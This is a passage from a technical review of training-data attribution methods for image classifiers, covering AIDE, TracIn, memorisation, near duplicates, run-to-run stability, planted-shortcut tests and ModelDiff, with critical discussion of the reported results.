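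Garima and colleagues used a harsher filter for their ImageNet lists, removing every misclassified training image before ranking the rest. This filter would remove B even from the explanation of B's near twin.

### AIDE

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, tried to keep outliers only where they are relevant. AIDE starts with influence functions and keeps the training examples whose influence is extreme compared with the rest. It then sorts them into four groups, shown here for a two-class problem:

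| | Proponents | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Same label as the prediction | Support | Oppose by contrast |
| Other label | Support by contrast | Oppose |

When last-layer TracIn is used with two classes and a representation that has no negative numbers, the labels alone determine the sign of the score, so both "by contrast" groups would be empty. Influence functions can put examples in these groups, such as the orange dog that helped a network recognise a striped fish.

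From each group, AIDE picks a small set $E$ that maximises

$$\sum_{z \in E}\big(0.2\,|I(z, z')| + 0.8\,P(z, z')\big) + 0.5\,D(E)$$

Here $P$ is the cosine similarity between the two representations, and $D$ is higher when the chosen examples differ more from one another. $P$ is low for an odd image that resembles nothing in the explained photograph, but high for one that is odd in the same way as the photograph. The weights were set by trial.

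The groups AIDE shows depend on why the user wants an explanation. For a correct prediction, it shows both groups of proponents, so the user can see what the network associates with each class. For an ambiguous image, it shows "support" and "oppose", the evidence for each of the two labels. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups, because the cause could be a mislabelled training image or a shortcut feature.

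On the planted rules, AIDE did about as well as influence functions or better. The table gives the share of listed proponents that followed the rule, then the share of listed opponents that broke it:

| Planted rule | AIDE | Influence functions | RelatIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.59, 0.25 |
| Messages under 30 characters with a question mark are spam | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.52, 0.74 | 0.22, 0.10 |
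| Messages with four digits in a row are not spam | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.31, 0.15 |

AIDE's only large advantage over influence functions is in finding short spam messages with a question mark. French messages probably resemble each other in any reasonable representation, so a plain nearest-neighbour search might find them too, but the comparison didn't include such a search.

For images, the evidence consists of individual cases. In one, the network classified a fish as a dog. The examples in "support" and "oppose" all showed people, while those in "support by contrast" did not. Nematov and colleagues concluded that the network used people as evidence for "dog", probably because more of the training photographs of dogs included them. They then found other misclassified photographs of fish with people in them. This makes the explanation plausible, but they did not compare these with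 photographs of fish that the network classified correctly, some of which may also include people. Removing the person from the photograph would test the explanation more directly.

In another case, the network predicted "dog" for a photograph of a dog and a fish that was labelled "fish". The opponents among the training images suggested that the labellers had used "fish" for photographs with both animals, and that the network had not learned this convention well. The ambiguous training images were useful here, and a filter that removes high-loss images might have hidden them.

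Nematov and colleagues also asked 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors, to rate AIDE's explanations. They report the answers for two levels of machine-learning knowledge:

| Share who agreed that | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction | Ambiguous prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the explanation helped them understand it (advanced) | 88% | 88% | 69% |
| the explanation helped them understand it (intermediate) | 87% | 67% | 73% |
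| "support" was useful (advanced) | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| "support" was useful (intermediate) | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Fewer participants, between 60% and 80%, found the two groups of opponents useful. All participants agreed that the contrast between groups helped. With about 16 people at each level, one person's answer changes a percentage by about 6 points, so most of the differences in the table mean little.

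Nematov and colleagues did not compare AIDE with another method because participants might have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. Without that comparison, the study can't show that AIDE is better than a plain list of proponents, or even than random images of the right class. Participants rated their own understanding, and the study did not test whether they could predict the classifier's outputs.

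### Debugging a dataset and explaining one prediction

Someone debugging a model wants to find the outliers, so it makes sense to leave the gradient lengths in. Barshan and colleagues themselves say that high-loss examples may suit someone trying to improve a model. But if the same images keep appearing whichever prediction is explained, it is simpler to rank the whole training set once by self-influence, as in the search for wrong labels, than to explain one prediction after another. Someone who wants to know what removing a group of those images would do needs a separate estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that ordinary influence functions tend to underestimate this effect when a model has many parameters for the amount of training data. Their correction and RelatIF are both sometimes abbreviated RIF, but they have different purposes.

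The gradient cosine and RelatIF are better for explaining one ordinary prediction, because their lists depend mainly on the photograph and not on which training images are hard for the network. The gradient cosine is simpler and did better in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. A cosine list alone could miss the cause of a wrong or ambiguous prediction, so it also helps to check the raw influence scores and keep the outliers that resemble the photograph, as AIDE does.

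## Do influential images show general features or quirks of the training set?

Dividing by the length of the gradient stops the ranking from favouring images that the network gets badly wrong, but even a perfect measure of influence could favour unusual images. If a classifier learns to rely on grass from a thousand images of cows in meadows, removing one of them changes almost nothing, because the other 999 still have the same effect. If the training set has only one image of a cow on snow, no other image can replace it. A ranking by leave-one-out influence therefore favours images whose effect no others duplicate, and it may barely show the features that the classifier learned from the most images.

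### One cow among a thousand

A very simple classifier shows how large this effect can be. It uses only the background, and its probability of "cow" is the share of cows among the training animals with that background, after adding one imaginary cow and one imaginary dog. A background absent from the training set therefore gets 0.5. All the real animals on the three backgrounds below are cows, and the last two columns give the rise in loss on a new cow with the same background.

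| Background | Training photographs | Cow probability | Rise in loss without one of them | Rise in loss without any of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.692 |
| Beach | 10 | 0.917 | 0.008 | 0.606 |
| Snow | 1 | 0.667 | 0.288 | 0.288 |

Removing all the meadow photographs raises the loss the most, by 0.692, although their individual effects are the smallest and add up to only 0.001.

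*LMD3* (2024) introduced a method of the same name for relating a language model's behaviour to its training text. The paper uses the name "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that one can trace a model's behaviour to specific training examples. It points out that this belief tacitly assumes there are only a few such examples, which is true of the snow cow but not of the meadow cows.

Real networks seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Effect of the Long Tail on Neural Network Compression*, Dam, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, 100 times each, leaving out a random 30% of the training images each time. Almost every training image had close to zero influence, averaged over the test set. The few exceptions changed accuracy by no more than about 0.0001, or one image in a test set of 10,000. But a small average can hide a strong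 effect on one prediction, since a training image that decided a single test prediction and no others would also average 0.0001.

### How far TracIn avoids the problem

Near copies are one reason Garima and colleagues prefer to divide the fall in loss among the training images rather than delete images. In the counting classifier, the idealised score would give the thousand meadow cows a total of 0.692, or about 0.0007 each, which is roughly 700 times each image's leave-one-out effect.

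This keeps the credit from disappearing, but it doesn't settle which images should get it. If the classifier counts the photographs one at a time, the first meadow cow lowers the loss by 0.288, the second by 0.118 and the thousandth by 0.000001, so a different order would give different cows the large scores. The checkpoint version, TracInCP, ignores the order within a run and gives near copies nearly equal scores. The top three of a thousand near copies would then share about 0.3% of the credit, and a slightly larger error could be enough to rank them first.

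A more sensible use of the scores is to add them up over groups. One could total the scores of all the training images that show grass, or of each cluster of images with similar gradients, like the clusters of zucchinis that Liu and Pruthi found. The total for grass could be large even if no meadow photograph stands out. (Somebody first has to think of grass, or recognise it in a cluster.)

### Memorisation and the long tail

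Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a classifier may have to memorise some training examples to be as accurate as possible. Photographs of a class fall into a few common subtypes and many rare ones. The rare subtypes, known as the long tail, together make up a significant part of the data. A classifier can't be expected to do well on a rare subtype until it has seen an example, and the training set may contain only one. That photograph can look just like a labelling error, because no other image supports its label. A classifier that ignored all such images would fail on the rare subtypes, so it does better to memorise them all, including any that are mislabelled.

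Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory by retraining. They defined the memorisation value of training image $i$ as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ included}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

Here $h$ is a newly trained network, $x_i$ is the image and $y_i$ is its label. The probabilities are over training runs, which differ by chance. If 95% of networks trained with an image of an odd cat classify it correctly, but only 20% of networks trained without it do, its memorisation value is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. An image of an ordinary cat might get 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01. The memorisation value also measures self-influence, but it uses the accuracy of retrained networks instead of gradients.

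The influence of training image $i$ on test image $j$ has the same form:

$$\text{infl}(i, j) = \Pr[h(x'_j) = y'_j \mid i \text{ included}] - \Pr[h(x'_j) = y'_j \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

If 80% of the networks trained on the odd cat image correctly classify a similar cat in the test set, and 55% of those trained without it do, the influence is 0.25.

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, instead of leaving out one image at a time. Each image was in the training set of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, so they could use the same networks to make estimates for all the images. The standard error of each estimate is at most about 0.024. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

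They then looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, with a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

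Feldman and Zhang take the last row as support for the long-tail theory, because most of the affected test images depend on a single training image. But this result comes partly from the method. Suppose a network recognises a test image only if it has seen at least one of several similar training images. Then any one of them makes a difference only when all the others are missing. If each is missing 30% of the time, an image with one substitute has an influence of 0.3. With two substitutes the influence is 0.09, already below the threshold, and with ten it is about 0.000006. The pairs are good evidence that some predictions depend on one image, but this search could never have found the images from which the network learned a common feature.

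For CIFAR-100, the researchers also removed all the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained the network 100 times. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So the removed images helped the network classify the test images they were paired with and hardly any others. This is about as close as the evidence comes to confirming that influential images show quirks of the training set rather than general features.

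Memorised images matter more as a group. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images included atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing the mislabelled ones may have improved accuracy, so 3.4 points could understate what the others contributed. Still, a network trained without any of the memorised images was only 3.4 points less accurate, so it must have learned most of what it can do from the ordinary ones.

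Another of their experiments is relevant to last-layer TracIn. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept its representation fixed, and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The search still found 457 high-influence pairs, but in most of them the two images had no visible similarity. Memorisation evidently happens mostly in the earlier layers, and last-layer TracIn scores, like this experiment, leave out how a training image changed those layers.

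### Wrong labels, near copies and rare subtypes

Quirks of the training set include wrongly labelled images and rare but correctly labelled ones, and some generalise worse than others. Both kinds can have equally high memorisation values, but memorising a wrong label rarely helps the model classify other images. *APEX* (2026) summarises research showing that the long tail contains both kinds and that they behave differently during training. For example, adding more photographs of cows on snow would make a cow on snow easier to learn, but adding photographs wouldn't correct the label on a horse labelled "cow".

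Feldman and Zhang found that when a training image had an influence above 0.4 on a test image, the two were almost always near duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the pairs had lower influences. In most of these, the two images looked very similar but did not come from the same set of photographs.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, counted such copies in CIFAR. They trained a small network and used its representation to find the closest training image to each test image. A person then checked the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped when 20 in a row were clearly different. The person counted a pair as duplicates if both images came from the same shot, perhaps with altered colours or cropping, or if the difference was visible only at second glance.

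| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Share of the test set with a duplicate, including duplicates within the test set | 3.25% | 10% |
| Error of a ResNet-110 on the full test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| Its error on images with a duplicate in the training set | 0% | 2.9% |
| Average rise in error of six networks after replacing the duplicates | 0.41 points | 2.73 points |

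The replacements were new images from CIFAR's source collection. The abstract describes the result as a 9% to 14% drop in accuracy, but these figures are relative increases in the error rate. The ranking of the six networks hardly changed. The problem also occurs outside CIFAR. *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the Fashion-MNIST test images as near duplicates, which lowered the accuracy of four simple classifiers by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

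When a near copy of the test image tops a list of influential images, the ranking is correct but doesn't help explain which feature the network used, because the two images share almost every feature, including shape, background and colours. It does suggest that the network might not have recognised the test image without the copy.

Copies within the training set have the opposite effect, because they hide influence. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, fine-tuned a small language model on questions and answers, some of which they included in five slightly different versions. These repeated examples had an average self-influence of 0.495, compared with 1.410 for examples that occurred once. Yet the model reproduced the repeated examples' answers more closely, with a text-similarity score about five times as high. It had memorised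 them better, but their influence was split among the five versions.

One suggested test for near duplicates is to divide the largest influence on an example by the second largest. This ratio averaged 9.1 for unique examples and 1.3 for those with near duplicates. In CIFAR-10, one training image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, measured as a change in loss, and a near duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. A ratio close to 1 is therefore a simple warning sign of near duplicates, although it can have other causes.

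Rare subtypes are the quirks of a training set that are worth learning. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a network on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, with and without a penalty that stops memorisation. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty sometimes improved accuracy. The long-tail theory predicts this failure on small classes, though such a strong penalty might also hinder ordinary learning from few images.

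What a network memorises may also help it classify images that aren't close look-alikes of the ones it memorised. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that an estimator which memorises all its training data can do well on new combinations of features, including many that were rare in training. For example, a classifier might learn an unusual coat pattern from one photograph and snow from another, and then recognise a cow with that coat standing in snow. The proof doesn't show how often image classifiers do this.

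An influential image can be unusual and still show something that generalises, but only to the few images that resemble it. A classifier may recognise cows in snow partly because of one such photograph, but it doesn't follow that the classifier recognises cows in general by features like those in the photograph.

### Removing 10,000 images at once

Even if common features don't depend on any one image, they might depend on a few thousand. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, tested this for the concept "snake", which covers 17 ImageNet classes, and for the concept of a boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, such as pomegranate seeds against a plain background.

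The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 images. To test whether a network had learned a concept, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the concept is present from the numbers in one of the network's layers. They used TRAK to score how much each training image contributed to the probe's predictions. They then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes.

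The new probes detected both concepts as accurately as before. Konz and colleagues report that removing even the top 10,000 images changed neither the concept's location in the network nor its probing sparsity (how few of the layer's numbers a probe needs to detect it). They conclude that the network learns a concept from many images rather than a few special ones.

This fits the redundancy argument, but several details weaken it as a test:

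- The retrained networks had to show the concept only in the layer where it had been clearest before, so the experiment says little about other layers.
- The probes' own training images stayed the same. A probe with about 2,200 labelled snakes to learn from might find a way to detect snakes in a network that had seen few of them, by combining features such as scales and coils.
- The test set for the boundary concept had 20 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 5 points.
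- The scores were mostly similar across the images that showed a concept. As the researchers themselves say, removing some of them then shouldn't have much effect.

A few thousand images can illustrate a concept even if the network didn't need them to learn it. The highest-scoring images for "snake" showed whole snakes when the probe was on a deeper layer and snake-like textures when it was on an early one. When probes were restricted to a few numbers, almost all the extreme images had a honeycomb texture that looked like snake scales. This makes scales a reasonable feature to test, whether or not the network learned them from these images.

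Single predictions can depend more heavily on a small number of training examples. Park and colleagues chose 400 training examples separately for each pair of photograph and caption. Removing only those examples clearly lowered the similarity their network computed for the pair.

### Quirks of one training run

All the quirks so far come from the dataset, so a new network trained on the same images would probably share them. Other images are influential only because of chance in one training run. Feldman and Zhang averaged over so many networks that their results should contain few such images. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 networks each time, about 82% of the pairs found in one search also appeared in the other. Networks with different architectures also gave similar memorised images and pairs.

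Scores from a single run are less dependable. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 MNIST images. They changed the random starting parameters, the order of the images or the batch size, and checked how many of the top tenth of training images stayed in the top tenth:

| Method | New starting parameters | New order | New batch size |
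|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 19% | 17% | 27% |
| Influence functions | 26% | 33% | 30% |
| Idealised TracIn | 55% | 19% | – |
| TracInCP | 56% | 79% | 75% |
| Gradient cosine | 55% | 71% | 72% |

K and Søgaard call all the methods extremely sensitive. That is fair for leave-one-out retraining and influence functions, whose scores barely correlated between runs, but it seems too harsh for TracInCP, which had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.95. However, people usually look at the top of the list, and nearly half of TracInCP's top tenth changed with the starting parameters, compared with about 90% for two unrelated rankings. The top three could be even less stable.

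A score can be stable without being useful. Ranking images by pixel distance would give the same list in every run because it doesn't use the network. In K and Søgaard's tests, the most stable methods were the worst at finding training images that the researchers had tampered with. Averaging each method's scores over several runs made the rankings much more stable, and averaged TracIn scores did best at finding the tampered images on both datasets.

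Redundancy in the training set probably explains much of why leave-one-out retraining, often the standard for judging the other methods, did so badly. Telling 0 from 1 is easy, and removing one of a thousand images has almost no effect, so the measured differences are mostly due to chance.

Averaging over training runs can recover a small effect, but it may take many runs. Suppose the loss on a photograph varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a training image raises it by 0.01 on average. It would take 800 runs with the image and 800 without it for that rise to be twice its standard error. A rise of 0.001 would take 80,000 of each.

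Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". In their view, the training set determines a probability distribution over networks, and each run draws one network from it. The influence of a training image is then the difference between the distributions with and without it. If $X$ is the output of a network trained with the image and $Y$ the output of one trained without it, there are several ways to measure the difference:

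$$\text{mean influence} = \mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Y), \qquad \text{variance influence} = \text{Var}(Y) - \text{Var}(X)$$

One can also use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.

A training image can affect how much a prediction varies between networks without changing the average prediction. Suppose every network trained with a certain image gives a photograph a cat probability of 0.6. Without the image, half of the networks give it 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The image's mean influence is zero, because the average is 0.6 either way. But removing the image raises the variance from 0 to 0.09, and if the only other class is dog, half of the networks would call the photograph a dog. A list based on averages would leave this image out, although it makes the prediction consistent across networks.

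Mlodozeniec and colleagues found images with a similar kind of influence in MNIST. They used influence functions to choose training images whose removal should make a network's output less variable from run to run without changing its average much. Retraining without those images confirmed the prediction. They tested this on a small network, and it isn't clear how well the approach works on large image classifiers.

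*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that one should decide which quantity to estimate before choosing an approximation. For explaining a classifier, the right quantity depends on whether the question is about one network or about a dataset. If a hospital uses a particular network, an image that mattered only in that network's training run helps explain what the network does, even if the image's role was accidental. Someone who wants to know what networks tend to learn from that hospital's chest X-rays should average over training runs and ignore such accidents.

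### Checking for quirks

The simplest check is to retrain the model with new random seeds and list the most influential images for the same photograph each time. Images that appear in only one list are probably there by chance. If the lists contain different images but share a theme, such as animals on grass, that theme is more trustworthy than any single image. However, retraining can't reveal wrong labels or near copies, because every run uses the same training set.

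Training on two disjoint halves of the data reveals quirks of the training set. The two lists of influential images have no images in common, so one compares what they show. If both lists show animals on grass, the theme doesn't depend on a particular photograph. If a striking image in one list has no counterpart in the other, and the predicted probability for the image being explained also differs between the halves, the prediction probably depends on that striking image. It takes several training runs per half to tell such a difference from chance. Near copies should go into the same half, since otherwise a single photograph could appear in both lists and look like a general pattern.

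The last check is whether the candidate feature predicts how the classifier responds to new images, such as cows with and without grass, and grass without cows. A search for near copies in the training set, as in Barz and Denzler's study, should come first to confirm that the images are new.

| What the list shows | New seeds | The other half of the data | Fresh images |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident of one run | disappears | disappears | little or no effect in other runs |
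| A wrong label | stays | disappears | little or no effect |
| A near copy | stays | disappears | little or no effect |
| A rare but real subtype | stays | may disappear | affects other images of that subtype |
| A common feature | theme stays | theme stays | affects many images |

Real cases will be less clear-cut than these expected outcomes. Comparing halves of the training set is least reliable for rare subtypes, because a real subtype with only one training image has no counterpart in the other half. If networks trained with that image recognise new photographs of the subtype more often than networks trained without it, what they learned from the image generalises.

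A shortcut feature can pass all of these checks. Grass appears in both halves of the training set, in every run and in new photographs of cows from the same source, so by this standard it is as general as the shape of a cow. The checks don't establish whether grass should count as evidence for "cow", and finding out where relying on it causes errors requires images from other settings.

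## Can influential images expose a feature nobody suspected?

Anyone who already suspects that a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows can test this with a photo of a cow on a beach, without using influential images. Influential images would be more useful if they could reveal a shortcut feature that nobody had suspected. Reported successes are weak evidence that they can, because researchers are more likely to report the lists of influential images in which they found something, and someone who notices grass in a list of cow images may have been looking for it.

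A stronger test is to plant a shortcut. The experimenter adds a mark to the training images of one class, trains a classifier, and confirms that it uses the mark, because a good explanation wouldn't show a mark that the classifier ignored. A person who doesn't know about the mark then judges the classifier from the explanation. If they knew about it, the test would only measure whether the explanation can confirm a suspicion.

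### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this test on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added one of three signals (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. In the main results for hands, that class was "pre-puberty".

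To confirm that a network $f$ relied on a signal, they took images without it that the network did not assign to the planted class $j$, added the signal, and measured how often the prediction changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[f(x \text{ with the signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

If a network assigns 200 hand images to stages other than "pre-puberty" and adding the tag switches 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on the signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

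They ranked the training images with influence functions. To save computation, they calculated these on a logistic regression that imitated the network using a compressed version of its internal numbers. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. Across 150 test images, the influence rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with rankings from representer points and 0.76 with those from TracIn, so the choice of method probably made little difference.

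To compare the two kinds of network, the researchers used Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test, here the share of top-ranked training images in the same class as the explained image. When the explained image contained the planted signal, this share was higher for the faulty networks, which relied on the signal, so their explanations looked better. This makes sense because a tagged hand matches other tagged hands, which all have the same label. When the explained image lacked the signal, a statistical test found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks.

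Adebayo and colleagues conclude that finding a shortcut with influential images requires knowing what it is and starting from an image that contains it. Their measure doesn't fully support this, because it counts only labels. Suppose the explained image is an untagged pre-puberty hand and the ten most influential training images are all pre-puberty hands with a tag. This list gets the same perfect score as ten untagged hands would, even though anyone looking at the images could see the tag.

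Whether people do see it is a separate question. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal, and others did not. Besides influential images, the study tested SmoothGrad, which produces a heat map of the pixels that matter for a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user supplies. These are the median ratings:

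| Explanation | Normal classifier, participants not told | Faulty classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Faulty classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** |

Participants who saw influential images gave a median rating of 3 in all four conditions. Uninformed participants who saw the images were more sceptical of the faulty classifier than those who saw no explanation, but they were just as sceptical of the normal one. Only informed participants with concept tests clearly rejected the faulty classifier. The study gives no sign that influential images helped people tell the two classifiers apart, although medians on a five-point scale are coarse and willingness to recommend a classifier only indirectly measures whether someone noticed a tag.

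*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown. Its results are more optimistic and suggest that some types may be effective. Such a score can show that an explanation contains information about the shortcut, but a person still has to notice that information.

Planted shortcuts also let researchers score attribution methods without human judges. If 10% of the training images have a tag and a method puts eight tagged images in its top ten for a tagged test image, it has done much better than chance. The *quanda* software toolkit (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) collects tests of attribution methods, including one for shortcut detection. Researchers had been writing their own versions with different assumptions, so their results were often not comparable. The toolkit also supplies altered datasets and trained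 networks, and supports TracIn, TRAK, influence functions and representer points. A shortcut test, however, requires knowing in advance which images have the tag. A high score shows that a method can find the right images, which is necessary but not sufficient for revealing an unknown shortcut.

### Comparing two kinds of network

A person looking at a list of influential images has to work out which of their many shared properties matters. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) made this easier by comparing two ways of training a network on the same images. Most properties affect networks trained either way, so the method removes the shared effects and looks at the rest.

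It starts from datamodels, which give each test image a list of coefficients, one for each training image. Shah and colleagues computed one such list for each training method and scaled both to length 1. If $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ are the two lists for a test image, the part of the first that the second doesn't share is

$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \big(\theta^{(1)} \cdot \theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}$$

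Suppose the test image shows a spider and there are only two training images (the numbers are invented):

| Training image | First method | Second method | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider on a leaf | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.17 |
| Spider on a web | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.22** |

Both kinds of network learn from both spider images, but the remainder shows that the first kind depends relatively more on the one with the web.

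The method then applies principal component analysis to the remainders of all the test images. Each component is a weighted combination of training images that matters for the first kind of network but much less for the second. For each component, the method lists the test images whose remainders match it best. A person looks at these images, guesses what they have in common, adds that property to other images and measures how both kinds of network respond.

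In one case, Shah and colleagues compared networks trained with and without data augmentation, which means randomly cropping and flipping the training images. The task was to sort ImageNet photographs into 17 broad groups of animals. Accuracy was 89% with augmentation and 81% without. One component led to photographs of spiders, all with a web in the background, unlike a random selection of spider photographs. Another led to salamanders with yellow dots. The researchers then laid a faint web or dot pattern over the test images:

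| Pattern added, at 30% opacity | Class | Rise in confidence with augmentation | Rise without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | 11 points | 1 point |
| Yellow dots | Salamander | 14 points | 2 points |

Elsewhere the paper gives 13 or 15 points instead of 11 for the web. The same pattern had almost no effect on the networks trained without augmentation. So although a pattern covering a whole photograph is unnatural and might change any network's output, that alone can't explain the result. Few people would have guessed that cropping and flipping make a network rely more on webs.

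Shah and colleagues found similar components when they used only the test images on which both kinds of network made the same prediction, so influence revealed something here that predictions alone might not have.

They also tried to automate the naming with CLIP, a network that matches images to text. In another comparison, some networks learned to tell landbirds from waterbirds from scratch, while others trained on ImageNet first. For one group of images, CLIP suggested "yellow", "canary" and "lemon", and adding a yellow square raised the landbird confidence of the networks trained from scratch by 12 points. For another group, it suggested "florists", "florist" and "faces". The researchers had noticed human faces in the backgrounds, and adding faces raised the landbird confidence of the pre-trained networks by up to 4 points. Someone who relied on "florists", the first suggestion, might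 have added flowers instead and seen no effect.

The subtraction that makes the lists easier to read also removes any feature that both kinds of network rely on equally, such as grass. Wang and colleagues found that shortcut features depend much more on the training data than on the training method, so a comparison of two training methods would miss many of them. ModelDiff is therefore better for finding the side effects of a change in training than for finding everything wrong with one classifier. It also describes the networks that a training method typically produces, and it requires training many of them, although a tenth as many as in the main experiments gave similar results.

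### Which part of the training image mattered?

Another way to narrow down the shared property is to mark the relevant region of each training image. Bacha and George do this with a method they call training feature attribution, published in October 2025. It starts from the gradient cosine between a training image $x$ and the explained image $z'$, and asks how the cosine would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly:

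$$\text{map}(x, z') = \nabla_x \cos\big(g(x),\, g(z')\big)$$

Such maps are usually noisy, so the researchers add random noise to copies of the training image, typically 50, compute a map for each, and average the maps.

A simplified example with two properties instead of pixels shows what the map measures. Suppose a network encodes a training photograph of a cow as 1 for grass and 1 for horns, and the explained photograph as 1 for grass and 0 for horns. The cosine between the two is 0.71. Raising the training photograph's grass value to 1.1 increases the cosine to 0.74, while raising its horns value to 1.1 instead lowers the cosine to 0.67. The map therefore gives grass a positive value and horns a negative one. If the explained photograph had horns but no grass, the signs would reverse.

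The map depends on the explained image in real networks too. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, Bacha and George's method highlighted the person when the explained image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. However, their maps of a network's intermediate layers use absolute values, which discard the sign, so they would mark the grass and the horns equally in the earlier example.

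To check the maps, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and chose 1,000 pairs of a test image and an image from a held-out pool that should help the network classify it. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels of each held-out image, replaced the others with the dataset's average colour, and took one training step on the result. The table shows the average change in loss on the test image, where lower is better:

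| Pixels kept | Highest-ranked pixels | Random pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

Keeping the highest-ranked pixels helped more than keeping random ones, and the difference was statistically significant when up to 60% of pixels were kept. The paper's introduction describes this as masking and retraining, but the test takes only one extra training step on a finished network, so it doesn't show which pixels the network originally learned from. Random pixels are also a fairly weak baseline. They scatter across the image and destroy every shape, while CIFAR-10 objects are mostly near the centre, so keeping a central patch might also have done well. Keeping 20% of the pixels helped less than keeping 10%, which suggests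 that the network responds erratically to images with so much missing.

Bacha and George then used the method to debug two classifiers. The first had labelled a sheep as a dog. The two training images that most strongly opposed the correct label were one of a Dalmatian that looked somewhat like the sheep and one of a dog and a sheep. The map of the second image highlighted the dog. Without the map, a viewer might have concluded that the sheep in that image was mislabelled and caused the error.

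In the second case, the researchers planted a shortcut. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, a standard heat map of the test image highlighted the sheep; it couldn't have highlighted the square because the image didn't have one. But the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps for those images highlighted the square.

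This is an exception to Adebayo and colleagues' advice to start from an image that contains the suspected signal. When a classifier fails because a shortcut is missing from the test image, the cause can be seen only in the training images. However, Bacha and George knew about the square and did not show the maps to anyone unaware of it.

They also varied the share of dog images with a patch in the training data of a network that classified dogs, ships and cars. As that share rose, the network classified more ships with a patch as dogs, and a larger part of the highlighted area fell inside the patch. The highlighted part may have grown partly because more of the training images had a patch to highlight.

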